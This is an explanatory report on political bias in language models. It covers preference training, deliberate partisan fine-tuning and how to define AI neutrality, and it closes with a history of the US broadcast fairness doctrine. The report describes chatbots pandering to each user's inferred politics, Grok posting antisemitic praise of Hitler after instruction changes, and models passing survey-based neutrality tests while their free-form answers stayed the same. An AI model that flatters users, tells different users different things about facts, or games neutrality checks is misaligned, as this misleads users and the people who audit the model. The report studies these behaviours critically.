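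The default answer also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left when the prompt gave no clue about the user and moved sharply right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The rightward shifts were eight times as large as the leftward ones. The paper's interpretation is that models adapt to the user they infer, and by default infer a left-leaning one. The difference could also arise because a model that starts on the left has less room to move further left.

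### How one rating changes a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rents. Answer A sets out who would gain, who would lose and what happened elsewhere. Answer B calls a cap the only decent policy and argues for it. A rater prefers Answer A.

The reward model gives each answer a score and turns the difference into a predicted chance that the rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

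If answers A and B both start with a score of 0, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers so that A scores higher and B lower. When A scores +0.5 and B scores −0.5, the predicted chance is 73%. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

The reward model uses the same internal numbers to score every answer, whether it is about rent caps or something else. This one rating therefore slightly raises the score of any answer that resembles A, whether in its calm tone, its use of evidence or its length. The rater gave no reason, so the training data don't show which of these features led to the preference. A single rating has almost no effect. But if thousands of raters prefer a certain tone, and one party's writers use that tone more often, the chatbot could also pick up some of the party's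 positions, even if no rater was thinking about politics.

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3.1, trains the chatbot directly on the pair of answers. In place of the two scores, it uses the change in the chatbot's probability of writing each answer since training began. If A has become twice as likely and B half as likely, A's probability relative to B's has grown fourfold, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Developers multiply this by a setting called beta, often 0.1, and put the result into the same formula. This gives a predicted chance of only 53% that A is preferred, so training keeps making A more likely relative to B.

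### Reward models trained only on facts

Raters judge tone, helpfulness and accuracy together, so it is hard to tell which of these introduces a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate accuracy. They first used 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics to test three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

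The researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four sets of facts, covering school science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They removed the little political material they found, at most about 2% of any set. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The effect was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes right-leaning statements scored higher.

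Fulay and colleagues could not explain this. They suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones might be worded alike, for example with more negations, so they trained a crude model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the pattern on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets. Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's sound more like an encyclopedia. The largest Pythia model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the team never used the reward models to train a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that training with no political aim can have a political side effect, but weak evidence about which side has the facts right.

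### Partisan training on purpose

Deliberately changing a model's political lean takes little data. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, had a large model write a preferred and a rejected answer to each of several thousand questions, drawing on Truth Social posts for a right-leaning set and Reddit posts for a left-leaning one. In one right-leaning pair, about how to find credible sources, the preferred answer relies on Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, and the rejected answer on the *New York Times* and the BBC. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train two small models on a single graphics processor, adjusting only a small fraction of the parameters. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used partisan answers without rejected alternatives and tested how few were needed. Rozado made partisan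 versions of GPT-3.5 by training it on magazine articles, book excerpts and synthetic answers.

| Experiment | Model | Partisan training data that moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 2,300 left-leaning or 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs |
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 | About 34,400 left-leaning or 31,800 right-leaning passages |
| Chen, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 example answers |
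| Chen, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 example answers mixed into 52,000 ordinary ones |

Rozado also trained a version on 14,293 passages meant to reconcile the two sides, and it ended up closer to the centre, so the same technique can reduce a lean.

Some of the tests behind these results are weak. Agiza and colleagues tracked the shift partly by having GPT-4 score answers to five questions, two of which were identical. Chen, He and colleagues instructed their models to give answers with "a distinct political ideology", so their test shows which side a model picks when it has to pick one. The models' answers to ordinary questions may have changed less. Training on 100 examples was also not always enough to shift a model. Llama 2 started out roughly neutral on immigration, and 100 left-leaning examples moved it far to the left, but 100 right-leaning examples barely moved it.

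### Does the change spread?

Those 100 examples were all about gender and sexuality, yet they changed the model's answers on race and the economy. Chen, He and colleagues had removed training questions that touched on the other topics. They saw the same spread in GPT-3.5, where right-leaning examples about race also moved answers about science to the right. The shift also appeared on the Political Compass Test, so it was not limited to their own questions.

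In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model on one political topic also shifts its answers on others. They used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, then recorded which neurons (small computing units inside the model) behaved differently in the two. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics. When the team copied the activity of these shared neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly changed answers on that topic. Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average.

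Training can also change a model's political answers by accident. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that training on ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions changed models' scores on political tests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to support teams from coastal states and another to support teams from the American South. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but the study found no clear reason for the particular changes. A company that retrains a model to fix a complaint about one subject should therefore retest it on all the others.

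Training can also change a model's test answers without changing its other answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained models to match the American public's answers to multiple-choice survey questions. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, but the models' free-form answers showed no discernible difference. If a regulator judged neutrality by multiple-choice survey questions, a company could pass without changing what its users read.

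### What it costs in accuracy

Feng and colleagues trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as the correct answers. On a measure that weights true and false items equally, the original model scored 88.8%. The versions trained on left-leaning news or Reddit posts scored 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-leaning versions scored 86.5% and 86.0%. That ordering would be expected if PolitiFact itself leans left. Regardless of overall score, each version was stricter with misinformation from the other side's media and more lenient with misinformation from its own. Combining the partisan models' judgments gave 90.9%, better than any one of them.

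These figures describe a small classifier from before the chatbot era, and the evidence for chatbots is much thinner. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that freezing the shared neurons did not reduce their models' general usefulness. Agiza and colleagues found that training on raw social media posts made answers sloppy, so they had a larger model write cleaner ones. Most of the partisan training experiments measured little besides politics, so they cannot rule out a loss of accuracy in a current commercial model.

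### Grok's instructions

On July 6, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI tried to steer its chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X, by adding instructions to its published system prompt. xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about political incorrectness.

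In its apology of July 12, xAI blamed a software update rather than that line, which had seemed the obvious cause. The update had brought back older instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremist users. xAI removed the old instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault. Outsiders cannot check how much each instruction contributed. On either account, a few sentences that never mentioned Jews or Hitler produced the posts within days, and no one at xAI had foreseen it.

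In later audits, Grok was milder but still unusual. Grok 4 was among the top scorers in Anthropic's paired-prompt test that November. Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's models were on average the most conservative of any company's, although every model they compared with American voters fell on the Democratic side. On the real user questions, they classed 13.4% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers as conservative, the highest share of any model, and 20.4% as liberal. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. Its average looks moderate partly because these slants cancel out, so an official who looked only at the average would miss them.

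### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation for models' usual left lean is that post-training strengthens it. Several teams have found this in different model families with different tests. There is also decent evidence that the training text leans left and that models' stances follow it, but for modern models that evidence is only correlational.

Other explanations are still conjecture:

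- Raters may pass on their own politics. This fits how preference training works, but none of these experiments compared raters of different parties.
- Models may inherit the lean from one another. Rozado suggested that developers spread ChatGPT's views by training on its answers. One result fits: Chen, He and colleagues saw Llama 2 move left after training on the 52,000 ordinary examples alone, and an earlier OpenAI model had written those. Rozado doubted that this could account for every chatbot.
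- The goals of post-training may themselves favour the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that making a model harmless and fair means teaching it principles that the left emphasises more. This is an argument about concepts, and the reversal on taxes in Fulay and colleagues' experiment shows that the pull is not uniform.
- Size may matter. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left on a German voting questionnaire, as Debevc and colleagues did on the Political Compass Test, but neither result explains why.

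None of these requires a company to want a left-leaning product, and Rozado warned against reading the results as proof that any company does. Trump's order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments "intentionally", so it may not cover a lean that arises as a side effect of training for politeness or accuracy, even if a test clearly detects that lean.

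## Can a model be both neutral and truthful?

A test can detect a political lean without showing whether the lean is a fault. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that humans are warming the planet, so a model that correctly says so will look slightly Democratic on any test that compares its answers with voters'. Whether that counts as bias depends on how bias is defined. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it published its paired-prompt test, that political bias has no agreed definition. Aldahoul and colleagues say that defining political bias properly requires defining neutrality first.

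### Five meanings of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral model may want it to refuse to take sides, treat mirrored requests equally, stay at the midpoint of public opinion, present several reasonable views, or follow the evidence. These demands differ greatly, as two questions show. "Is recent warming mainly caused by humans?" is a question of fact, and climate scientists answer yes with great confidence. "Should there be a carbon tax?" depends partly on values, such as how much income people today should give up to protect future generations.

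| Meaning of neutrality | Is recent warming mainly caused by humans? | Should there be a carbon tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | No answer | No answer |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Equally good help for users arguing yes and users arguing no | Equally good help for users arguing yes and users arguing no |
| Midpoint of public opinion | Whatever the average voter in that country currently believes | A lukewarm answer, if voters are split |
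| Several reasonable views | "Yes" or a debate, depending on whose views count as reasonable | The main arguments on each side |
| Following the evidence | Yes | The likely effects on emissions, prices and incomes, but no verdict |

On the carbon tax, a model can be neutral in most of these ways at once. It can describe the likely effects, set out the main arguments, and write an equally good essay for whichever side the user picks. Refusing to answer is incompatible with the others because the user learns nothing. Taking the midpoint is also awkward, since a small carbon tax is itself a policy with opponents on both sides.

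On global warming, a model can reliably give the correct answer only by following the evidence. If it had to match public opinion, it would have to change its answer whenever opinion changed. A test that requires equal treatment of mirrored requests could reward a model for defending a false claim as persuasively as a true one, unless the grader also checks accuracy.

Much of this conflict disappears if different requests get different standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure, which the evaluation group Forum AI developed from interviews with senior experts. A grader first decides what kind of request the user made. If the user asks for the case against a carbon tax, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails. A question about what the government "should" do calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user.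 An answer also fails if it treats a poorly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one, so a model could not pass by presenting the cause of global warming as an open debate.

Two experts separately applied these rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which way a failing answer leaned was only 0.65, just under the team's minimum of 0.67. The rules seem clear enough to use, but consistent application doesn't show that they are good rules. Goldfarb and colleagues leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have drawn the lines elsewhere.

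### Who counts as a side?

A model that presents several reasonable views needs a rule for which views are reasonable. If the rule is too lenient, the model creates false balance by giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one, and users may conclude that experts are divided when they are not.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed letting the people who disagree judge the answers. Each answer gets an average approval score from each side, from 0 to 1. An answer is ruled out if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. Of those that remain, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between its two scores. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval".

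Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a definition of neutrality based on approval from both sides of an issue. They surveyed 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including a carbon tax. GPT's ordinary answers had average approval of 0.60 from the more conservative side and 0.72 from the more liberal side. Grok's had 0.60 and 0.61. Answers in a fixed balanced format, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs, had 0.68 and 0.69. These were as even as Grok's but more approved of by both sides, which is why the definition requires high approval as well as equal approval. On 60% of the issues, the balanced format was the most neutral of the eight kinds of answer tested.

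People's approval dropped by less than 10% when answers were balanced rather than written entirely from their own side, though conservatives' approval dropped by 26% on abortion. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues chose disputes over values, so their results don't show how the method would handle a factual question such as the cause of global warming. They expect the method to reward accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. That is plausible but untested. People who reject the human role in warming would presumably rate an answer poorly if it stated that role plainly, and a vaguer answer could then score higher.

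Their suggested rule for choosing sides adds to the difficulty because it is based on how many people hold a position, not on the evidence for it. If an answer has room for four positions, it must include the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. A false belief would qualify if enough people held it. Stray largely accepts this. In Stray's view, a model need not normally bring up flat-earth arguments, but it should if the user believes them, because the arguments for a round earth might then persuade the user. This is compatible with truthfulness as long as the model also identifies the correct side, which the user may not approve of.

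### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition of neutrality can fully succeed. Their first argument is that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so nobody can be neutral about everything. This is true, but a referee who believes in the rules of football can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues accept that a more limited neutrality may be possible for anyone who shares the underlying values. Their objection has more force when a political movement rejects those values or ordinary standards of evidence, because then the rules themselves are in dispute.

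They add that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderates hold political positions too. This is a good argument against defining neutrality as a midpoint, but not against defining it as helping both sides equally, because a model can do that without taking a position on the spectrum.

They also argue that a model can't avoid the problem by staying silent, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. In a country without a carbon tax, a model that refuses to discuss one may help preserve the status quo. Hall raised a similar worry about neutral answers in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business. But silence protects the status quo only if the missing answers would have weakened it. If those answers would have put voters off the tax, silence helps the tax's supporters.

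The argument from inaction shows that even-handed behaviour can have uneven effects, but Stray gives a good reason not to aim for zero effect. A model trained so that conversations with it never changed anyone's vote would have to withhold good arguments, or lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. A paired-prompt test avoids both problems by comparing the answers themselves. Their technical argument is that biased data and raters shape every model, and that chance can tilt a single answer even if the model is neutral on average. This fairly describes current models, but one could say much the same about accuracy, and it would be odd to conclude that accuracy is impossible.

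The argument against neutrality works if neutrality means having no values or giving answers that affect every side equally, but it is much weaker if neutrality means treating people and arguments evenly. Fisher and colleagues come fairly close to this view, since they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | Definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
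| Refusal | M(x) = ∅, an answer with no content | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | M(x) differs from a direct answer by more than a set distance k | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) contains every reasonable viewpoint | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | M(x) is a slanted answer plus a description of its slant | The slant can still influence users |
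| Uniform neutrality | M(x) stays about the same when details of the user or topic change | Ignores users' individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares the user's slant | Reinforces existing beliefs |
| System transparency | The developer describes the whole model's slant | The slant can still influence users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Answers across all available models vary by more than k | Contradictory answers and unsafe models |

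Only the word "reasonable" in these definitions concerns truth. A model that gave every user the same falsehood would satisfy uniform neutrality. Reflective neutrality conflicts with truthfulness most directly, and some chatbots already show a version of it. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots by having language models pose as users with different politics and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with them. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users. A liberal and a conservative might both be happy with such a chatbot, but if it gives them different answers about how certain a fact is, at least one answer is wrong.

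Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing which approximation of neutrality to use in a given answer. A question about where to vote gets a plain answer, and a question about gun control gets several views. They name "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard case. One branch depends on whether the facts are "contested", but they don't specify by whom, which matters here because many politicians contest the facts and few climate scientists do.

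Models can also produce false balance. Fisher and colleagues asked models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They saw no real debate on these questions and expected direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and GPT-4o in 35%. Both models are now old, and the researchers themselves chose what answers to expect.

### Separating viewpoints from reasoning

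Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock start from truth-seeking instead. In *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, they distinguish a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity. Viewpoint preferences (VP) are its tendency to favour certain views, people or institutions. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers how fairly it tests claims, how accurately it recalls facts and presents other people's arguments, and how well its forecasts match events. They define ideological bias (IB) as what remains of the preference after allowing for integrity:

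IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9, and 0.30 if its integrity is 0.5.

The formula makes sense for global warming. A model that firmly says humans are the main cause has a strong viewpoint, but it isn't biased if a fair reading of the evidence supports that view. The formula works less well for a carbon tax, because it assigns zero bias at perfect integrity, whatever the model's preference. A flawless reasoner that urged every user to support the tax would count as unbiased, even though evidence alone cannot settle how much weight to give the interests of future people. Integrity is also a composite, so a model could score well on forecasting and factual recall while being careless about immigration.

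The framework's turnabout test is more convincing than the formula. A researcher gives the model the same material twice, changing only the political cue. For example, the model might assess two studies with the same design, one finding that a carbon tax destroyed jobs and the other that it created them. If the model criticises the method of only one study, it is applying a double standard.

In 2026, Rozado reported that thirty models modestly favoured work attributed to left-leaning people when judging proofs, computer code, paintings or CVs. More capable models did so less. When the models judged politically framed evidence, such as news articles, research designs and economic indicators, the left-leaning asymmetry was larger and did not shrink with capability. Telling the models to be rigorous or to ignore political cues only partly reduced this asymmetry.

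Some of that larger asymmetry could reflect sound judgement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that ignoring who made a claim is itself a substantive policy about evidence rather than a neutral default. An author's party is irrelevant to a mathematical proof, but a news outlet's record of accuracy should affect how much we trust its next report. A test that swaps one outlet for another can therefore count reasonable distrust as bias, unless the two have similar records.

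The framework still answers much of the argument that neutrality is impossible. It describes a kind of even-handedness that researchers can test without finding a political midpoint or knowing a developer's intentions. It doesn't settle questions of value, and it works only for people who already agree on what counts as good evidence.

### When a rule demands both

Trump's order requires both truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but Rozado and Tetlock observe that it does not specify how to reconcile them when they conflict. There is a good case that they seldom will, because truthfulness can govern questions of fact and neutrality can govern the disagreements that remain once the facts are established. A model would then confirm that the climate is warming, describe what carbon taxes tend to do, and let the user decide whether to support them. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*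 similarly recommends putting factual accuracy first and staying neutral on most lawful questions of value.

Some evidence suggests that a model can be both neutral and truthful. Goldfarb and colleagues' experts judged neutrality fairly consistently under rules that separate factual questions from "should" questions. In Stray and colleagues' survey, people rated balanced answers almost as fair as answers that took their own side, with an average drop of no more than 2%. Attributing claims to the people who hold them can also help. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) distinguishes asking a model what experts believe from asking what it believes itself. Even someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet can accept an accurate report that climate scientists think they are.

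The argument that an official must choose between neutrality and truthfulness starts with questions that mix facts and values. The answer to the factual-sounding question "Would a carbon tax hurt poor families?" depends on how the government spends the revenue, and the model has to describe one version of the tax first. Stray notes that a writer can mislead people with true statements alone, through omission or emphasis. A model that passes every fact-check can therefore still favour one side.

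Sometimes the parties also dispute whether a question is factual at all. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion. Yet researchers can test whether employers treat otherwise identical applicants differently by race. An official might call a model's answer ideological for including such research, while another could call it untruthful for leaving the research out.

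Models also differ in how they assess evidence. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) compared how four model families evaluated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Grok's Fast versions gave it credibility scores of 70 to 75, two to five times as high as the other models' scores. An official who enforces a truth-seeking requirement has to judge between these assessments, because accepting every company's account of the evidence would make the requirement meaningless.

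Accurate answers may also fail to look neutral. If one party makes more false claims on a subject, an accurate model will correct that party more often, and a simple count of corrections will show a political lean. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on facts, and even those models acquired a political lean.

A model can be both neutral and truthful if the rule puts accuracy first and requires neutrality only where the evidence leaves room for reasonable disagreement. Without that ranking, an official could reject one model for stating an unwelcome fact and another for omitting it. Even with it, someone has to decide where reasonable disagreement is possible, which is hardest on the subjects that most divide the political parties.

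## What happened when the US government required broadcasters to be balanced?

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. To enforce this rule, known as the fairness doctrine, the FCC had to decide which subjects were controversial, whose views counted and how to recognise a violation. Any agency judging chatbots would have to make the same decisions.

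### From silence to balance

Radio stations on the same frequency were drowning one another out, so in 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, to allocate frequencies and grant licences in the public interest. By 1929 regulators had concluded that the public interest called for free competition between opposing views, and they later refused some licences on that ground.

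In 1941 the FCC went further and barred broadcasters from supporting any candidate or cause. A former employee of a Boston radio network had complained that its owner used a station, WAAB, to attack politicians he disliked. The former employee's company, Mayflower Broadcasting, applied for WAAB's frequency. The FCC let the owner keep it after the network dropped its editorials, but announced the ban in its Mayflower decision.

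This was neutrality in the sense of refusing to take sides, and the FCC gave it up after eight years. In a 1949 report on editorializing, it allowed stations to give their own opinions if they also aired other people's. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a 2011 report for Congress, sets out the two duties that resulted:

- A station had to devote a reasonable share of its time to controversial issues of public importance.
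- It had to make time available for contrasting views "held by responsible elements" on those issues.

Under the second duty, a station had to look for opposing speakers itself and, if no sponsor would pay, put them on the air at its own expense. It did not have to give them equal time. The station chose the format and the speakers, and nobody had a general right to appear. The FCC applied the doctrine well beyond elections, to programmes about pay television and socialist government, and even to a nutritionist's advice on diet.

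In 1967 the FCC added two specific rules. The personal attack rule applied when a station aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial issue. The station had a week to notify that person, send them a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer them airtime to reply. Newscasts, news interviews and attacks by candidates on each other were exempt. The political editorial rule gave a station that endorsed a candidate 24 hours to notify the other candidates and offer them airtime to reply.

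### How the FCC handled a complaint

The FCC relied on complaints, because it could not listen to every station. Suppose a television station in 1975 aired an hour-long programme in favour of building a nuclear power plant nearby:

1. An opponent of the plant complained to the FCC, naming the station, the issue and the date. The opponent also had to give some reason to think that the station had not covered the other side in its other programmes.
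2. FCC staff dismissed the complaint if it lacked these details, and most complaints ended there. Otherwise they wrote to the station and asked for its account.
3. The station searched its records for programmes that had included opponents of the plant, often with a lawyer's help. The FCC asked whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith across its programming, so a single one-sided programme was not a violation.
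4. If the FCC ruled against the station, it usually told it to give time to the missing view.
5. The FCC could also consider the violation when the licence came up for renewal, which at the time happened every three years. It could favour a rival applicant or, in the worst case, refuse to renew.

In the mid-1970s the FCC received thousands of fairness complaints a year and ruled against the broadcaster in well under 1% of them. These figures suggest that officials seldom overrode a station's judgement. They are a weaker guide to the burden on stations, because a station that won still had to pay its lawyer, and they leave out programmes that stations decided not to make.

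### *Red Lion* and the scarcity argument

The constitutional test began with a dispute at WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company. On November 27, 1964, it aired a 15-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis about Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book on the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

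At oral argument before the Supreme Court, a lawyer explained that the FCC had treated the truth of Hargis's broadcast as immaterial. Under the personal attack rule, an accurate attack created the same right of reply as a false one, so the rule differed from a truthfulness requirement.

An appeals court in Washington sided with the FCC, while one in Chicago struck down the 1967 rules in a separate case. The Supreme Court decided the cases together in June 1969, upholding the order and the rules by 7 votes to 0. In his opinion in *Red Lion v. FCC*, Justice Byron White reasoned from the physical limits of radio. If 100 people want to broadcast but there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away or nobody will be heard. The 10 who get licences have no better constitutional claim to the airwaves than the others. Since the government could have made several users share each frequency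 by the day or week, it could also take the smaller step of requiring a licensee to share some time with people who disagree. White therefore put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters.

The broadcasters replied that stations would avoid controversy if every attack or endorsement obliged them to give away airtime. White agreed that this would be serious but called the danger speculative, since the networks did not claim they planned to cut their coverage. He said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage overall. He also thought the FCC could require timid stations to cover public issues.

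The Supreme Court's decision was narrower than is often assumed. It upheld a right of reply to personal attacks and political editorials, but expressly did not approve every FCC ruling on programmes. Justice White wrote that more serious questions would arise if the FCC stopped a station from airing a programme or its own views, or if it favoured some views over others when deciding which excluded views stations had to air.

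Scarcity is the weakest part of the argument. As Judge Robert Bork pointed out in a 1986 appeals court opinion, every economic good is scarce, including newsprint, yet the government may not edit newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court had struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. White's better argument for treating broadcasters differently was that, even if new frequencies became available, established stations would keep the audiences and network contracts they had gained because the government once chose them over their rivals. That reasoning depends on a privilege the government granted, so it wouldn't apply to a company that became large without one.

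### Using the rules against critics

The Democratic National Committee helped with Cook's legal costs as part of a wider effort to use fairness complaints against conservative radio programmes. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under President John F. Kennedy, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided it was too expensive to continue (quoted in Gattuso, 2007, *Back to Muzak?*).

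Martin Firestone, a former FCC staff member, explained in a memo to the committee why this could work. Small stations carried the conservative programmes because the producers paid cash. If each broadcast brought demands for free reply time, the stations would find the programmes a nuisance and drop them. During Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, a group called the National Council for Civic Responsibility used the doctrine to press stations to air rebuttals. Wayne Phillips, who worked for the Democratic National Committee, later said that inhibiting the broadcasters had mattered even more than the free airtime.

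Gattuso wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to argue against reviving the doctrine, but the admissions are more credible because they come from Democrats describing their own side's tactics. The admissions are good evidence of what the campaigners wanted, but much weaker evidence of how many programmes disappeared, since Phillips and Ruder had reason to exaggerate their success. The campaign didn't require a biased FCC, because even a complaint that the FCC eventually dismissed could cost a station money.

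President Richard Nixon's threats concerned licences more than fairness complaints. In a White House recording from September 1972, he predicted that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate coverage, because its owner also had television stations with licences to renew. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company had to defend itself.

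WXUR, in Media, Pennsylvania, is the station usually cited as having lost its licence over the fairness doctrine. A seminary led by Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher and radio host, bought it in 1965. Local religious and civil rights groups opposed renewing its licence, and the FCC refused to renew it in 1970, although its own hearing examiner had recommended renewal. The FCC found that WXUR had failed to air contrasting views, had broken the personal attack rule and had misled the FCC about its programming plans. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, but the two judges in the majority agreed only on the ground that WXUR had misled the FCC. The third judge, David Bazelon, dissented because the public had lost access to the station's ideas. WXUR went off the air in 1973.

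WXUR is an imperfect example of the doctrine silencing a critic, because its owners would have lost the licence anyway for their misstatements. The case still shows how a rule meant to increase the number of viewpoints on air could reduce it.

### Did the doctrine reduce coverage?

In a 1974 report, the FCC found no good evidence that the fairness doctrine discouraged coverage of controversial issues, but by 1985 it had concluded that it did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC's 1985 report focused on the difference between the duty to cover controversial issues and the duty to present opposing views on them. Most enforcement concerned the second duty, because people complained when a station aired a view they disliked, but few complained about a subject it never covered. A cautious manager could therefore avoid nearly all risk by not covering controversial issues.

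In one of the FCC's examples, a radio station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults that it had already spent money preparing, because it feared the cost of a fairness challenge. In another, the Glass Packaging Institute and the National Rifle Association reported that some stations would not sell them advertisements about ballot measures. Running those advertisements could have obliged the stations to give the other side free time.

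This evidence has clear weaknesses. Much of it came from broadcasters, who wanted to be rid of the rule, and Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman at the time, already opposed it. A list of cancelled programmes also can't show the net effect without a count of the programmes and replies that stations aired because of the doctrine. But the incentive the FCC described follows from the way enforcement worked, whether or not the broadcasters were honest.

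In a 1997 study, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared the share of radio stations with news, talk and public affairs formats before and after the 1987 repeal of the fairness doctrine. The share rose steeply afterwards, especially on the AM band, as would be expected if the doctrine had discouraged such programmes.

Other changes could have produced much of this rise. Music listeners had been moving to FM, which sounds better, so AM stations needed other programming. Cheap national programmes also became available. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show, for example, began national syndication in 1988, and stations could carry it without a fee if they set aside four minutes an hour for the distributor's advertisements. Hazlett and Sosa also counted formats rather than viewpoints. Ten stations with the same one-sided host would count as ten more informational stations, though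 a listener might hear fewer opposing views than before.

The doctrine's defenders regard that loss as the main objection to repeal. They argue that the rule added opposing speech without banning any opinion. A 1967 FCC ruling supports them. It held that cigarette advertisements raised a controversial issue, so stations had to carry anti-smoking messages too, and cigarette consumption per person fell while those messages were on the air. Defenders also point to WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that promoted segregation and interfered with network coverage of the civil rights movement. Black viewers in Jackson had few other stations to watch. In 1969 an appeals court overturned the renewal of WLBT's licence.

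There is good evidence that the doctrine discouraged some coverage, but only poor evidence of how much. It probably did the most harm at small stations, which could least afford a lawyer. Its benefits were greatest where a few stations controlled what a community heard.

### Repeal

Removing the doctrine took several steps, partly because it was unclear whether Congress had made it law. A 1959 amendment mentioned broadcasters' duty to allow discussion of conflicting views. In 1986 an appeals court held that the amendment allowed the FCC to enforce the doctrine but did not require it to. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to make the doctrine mandatory, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it.

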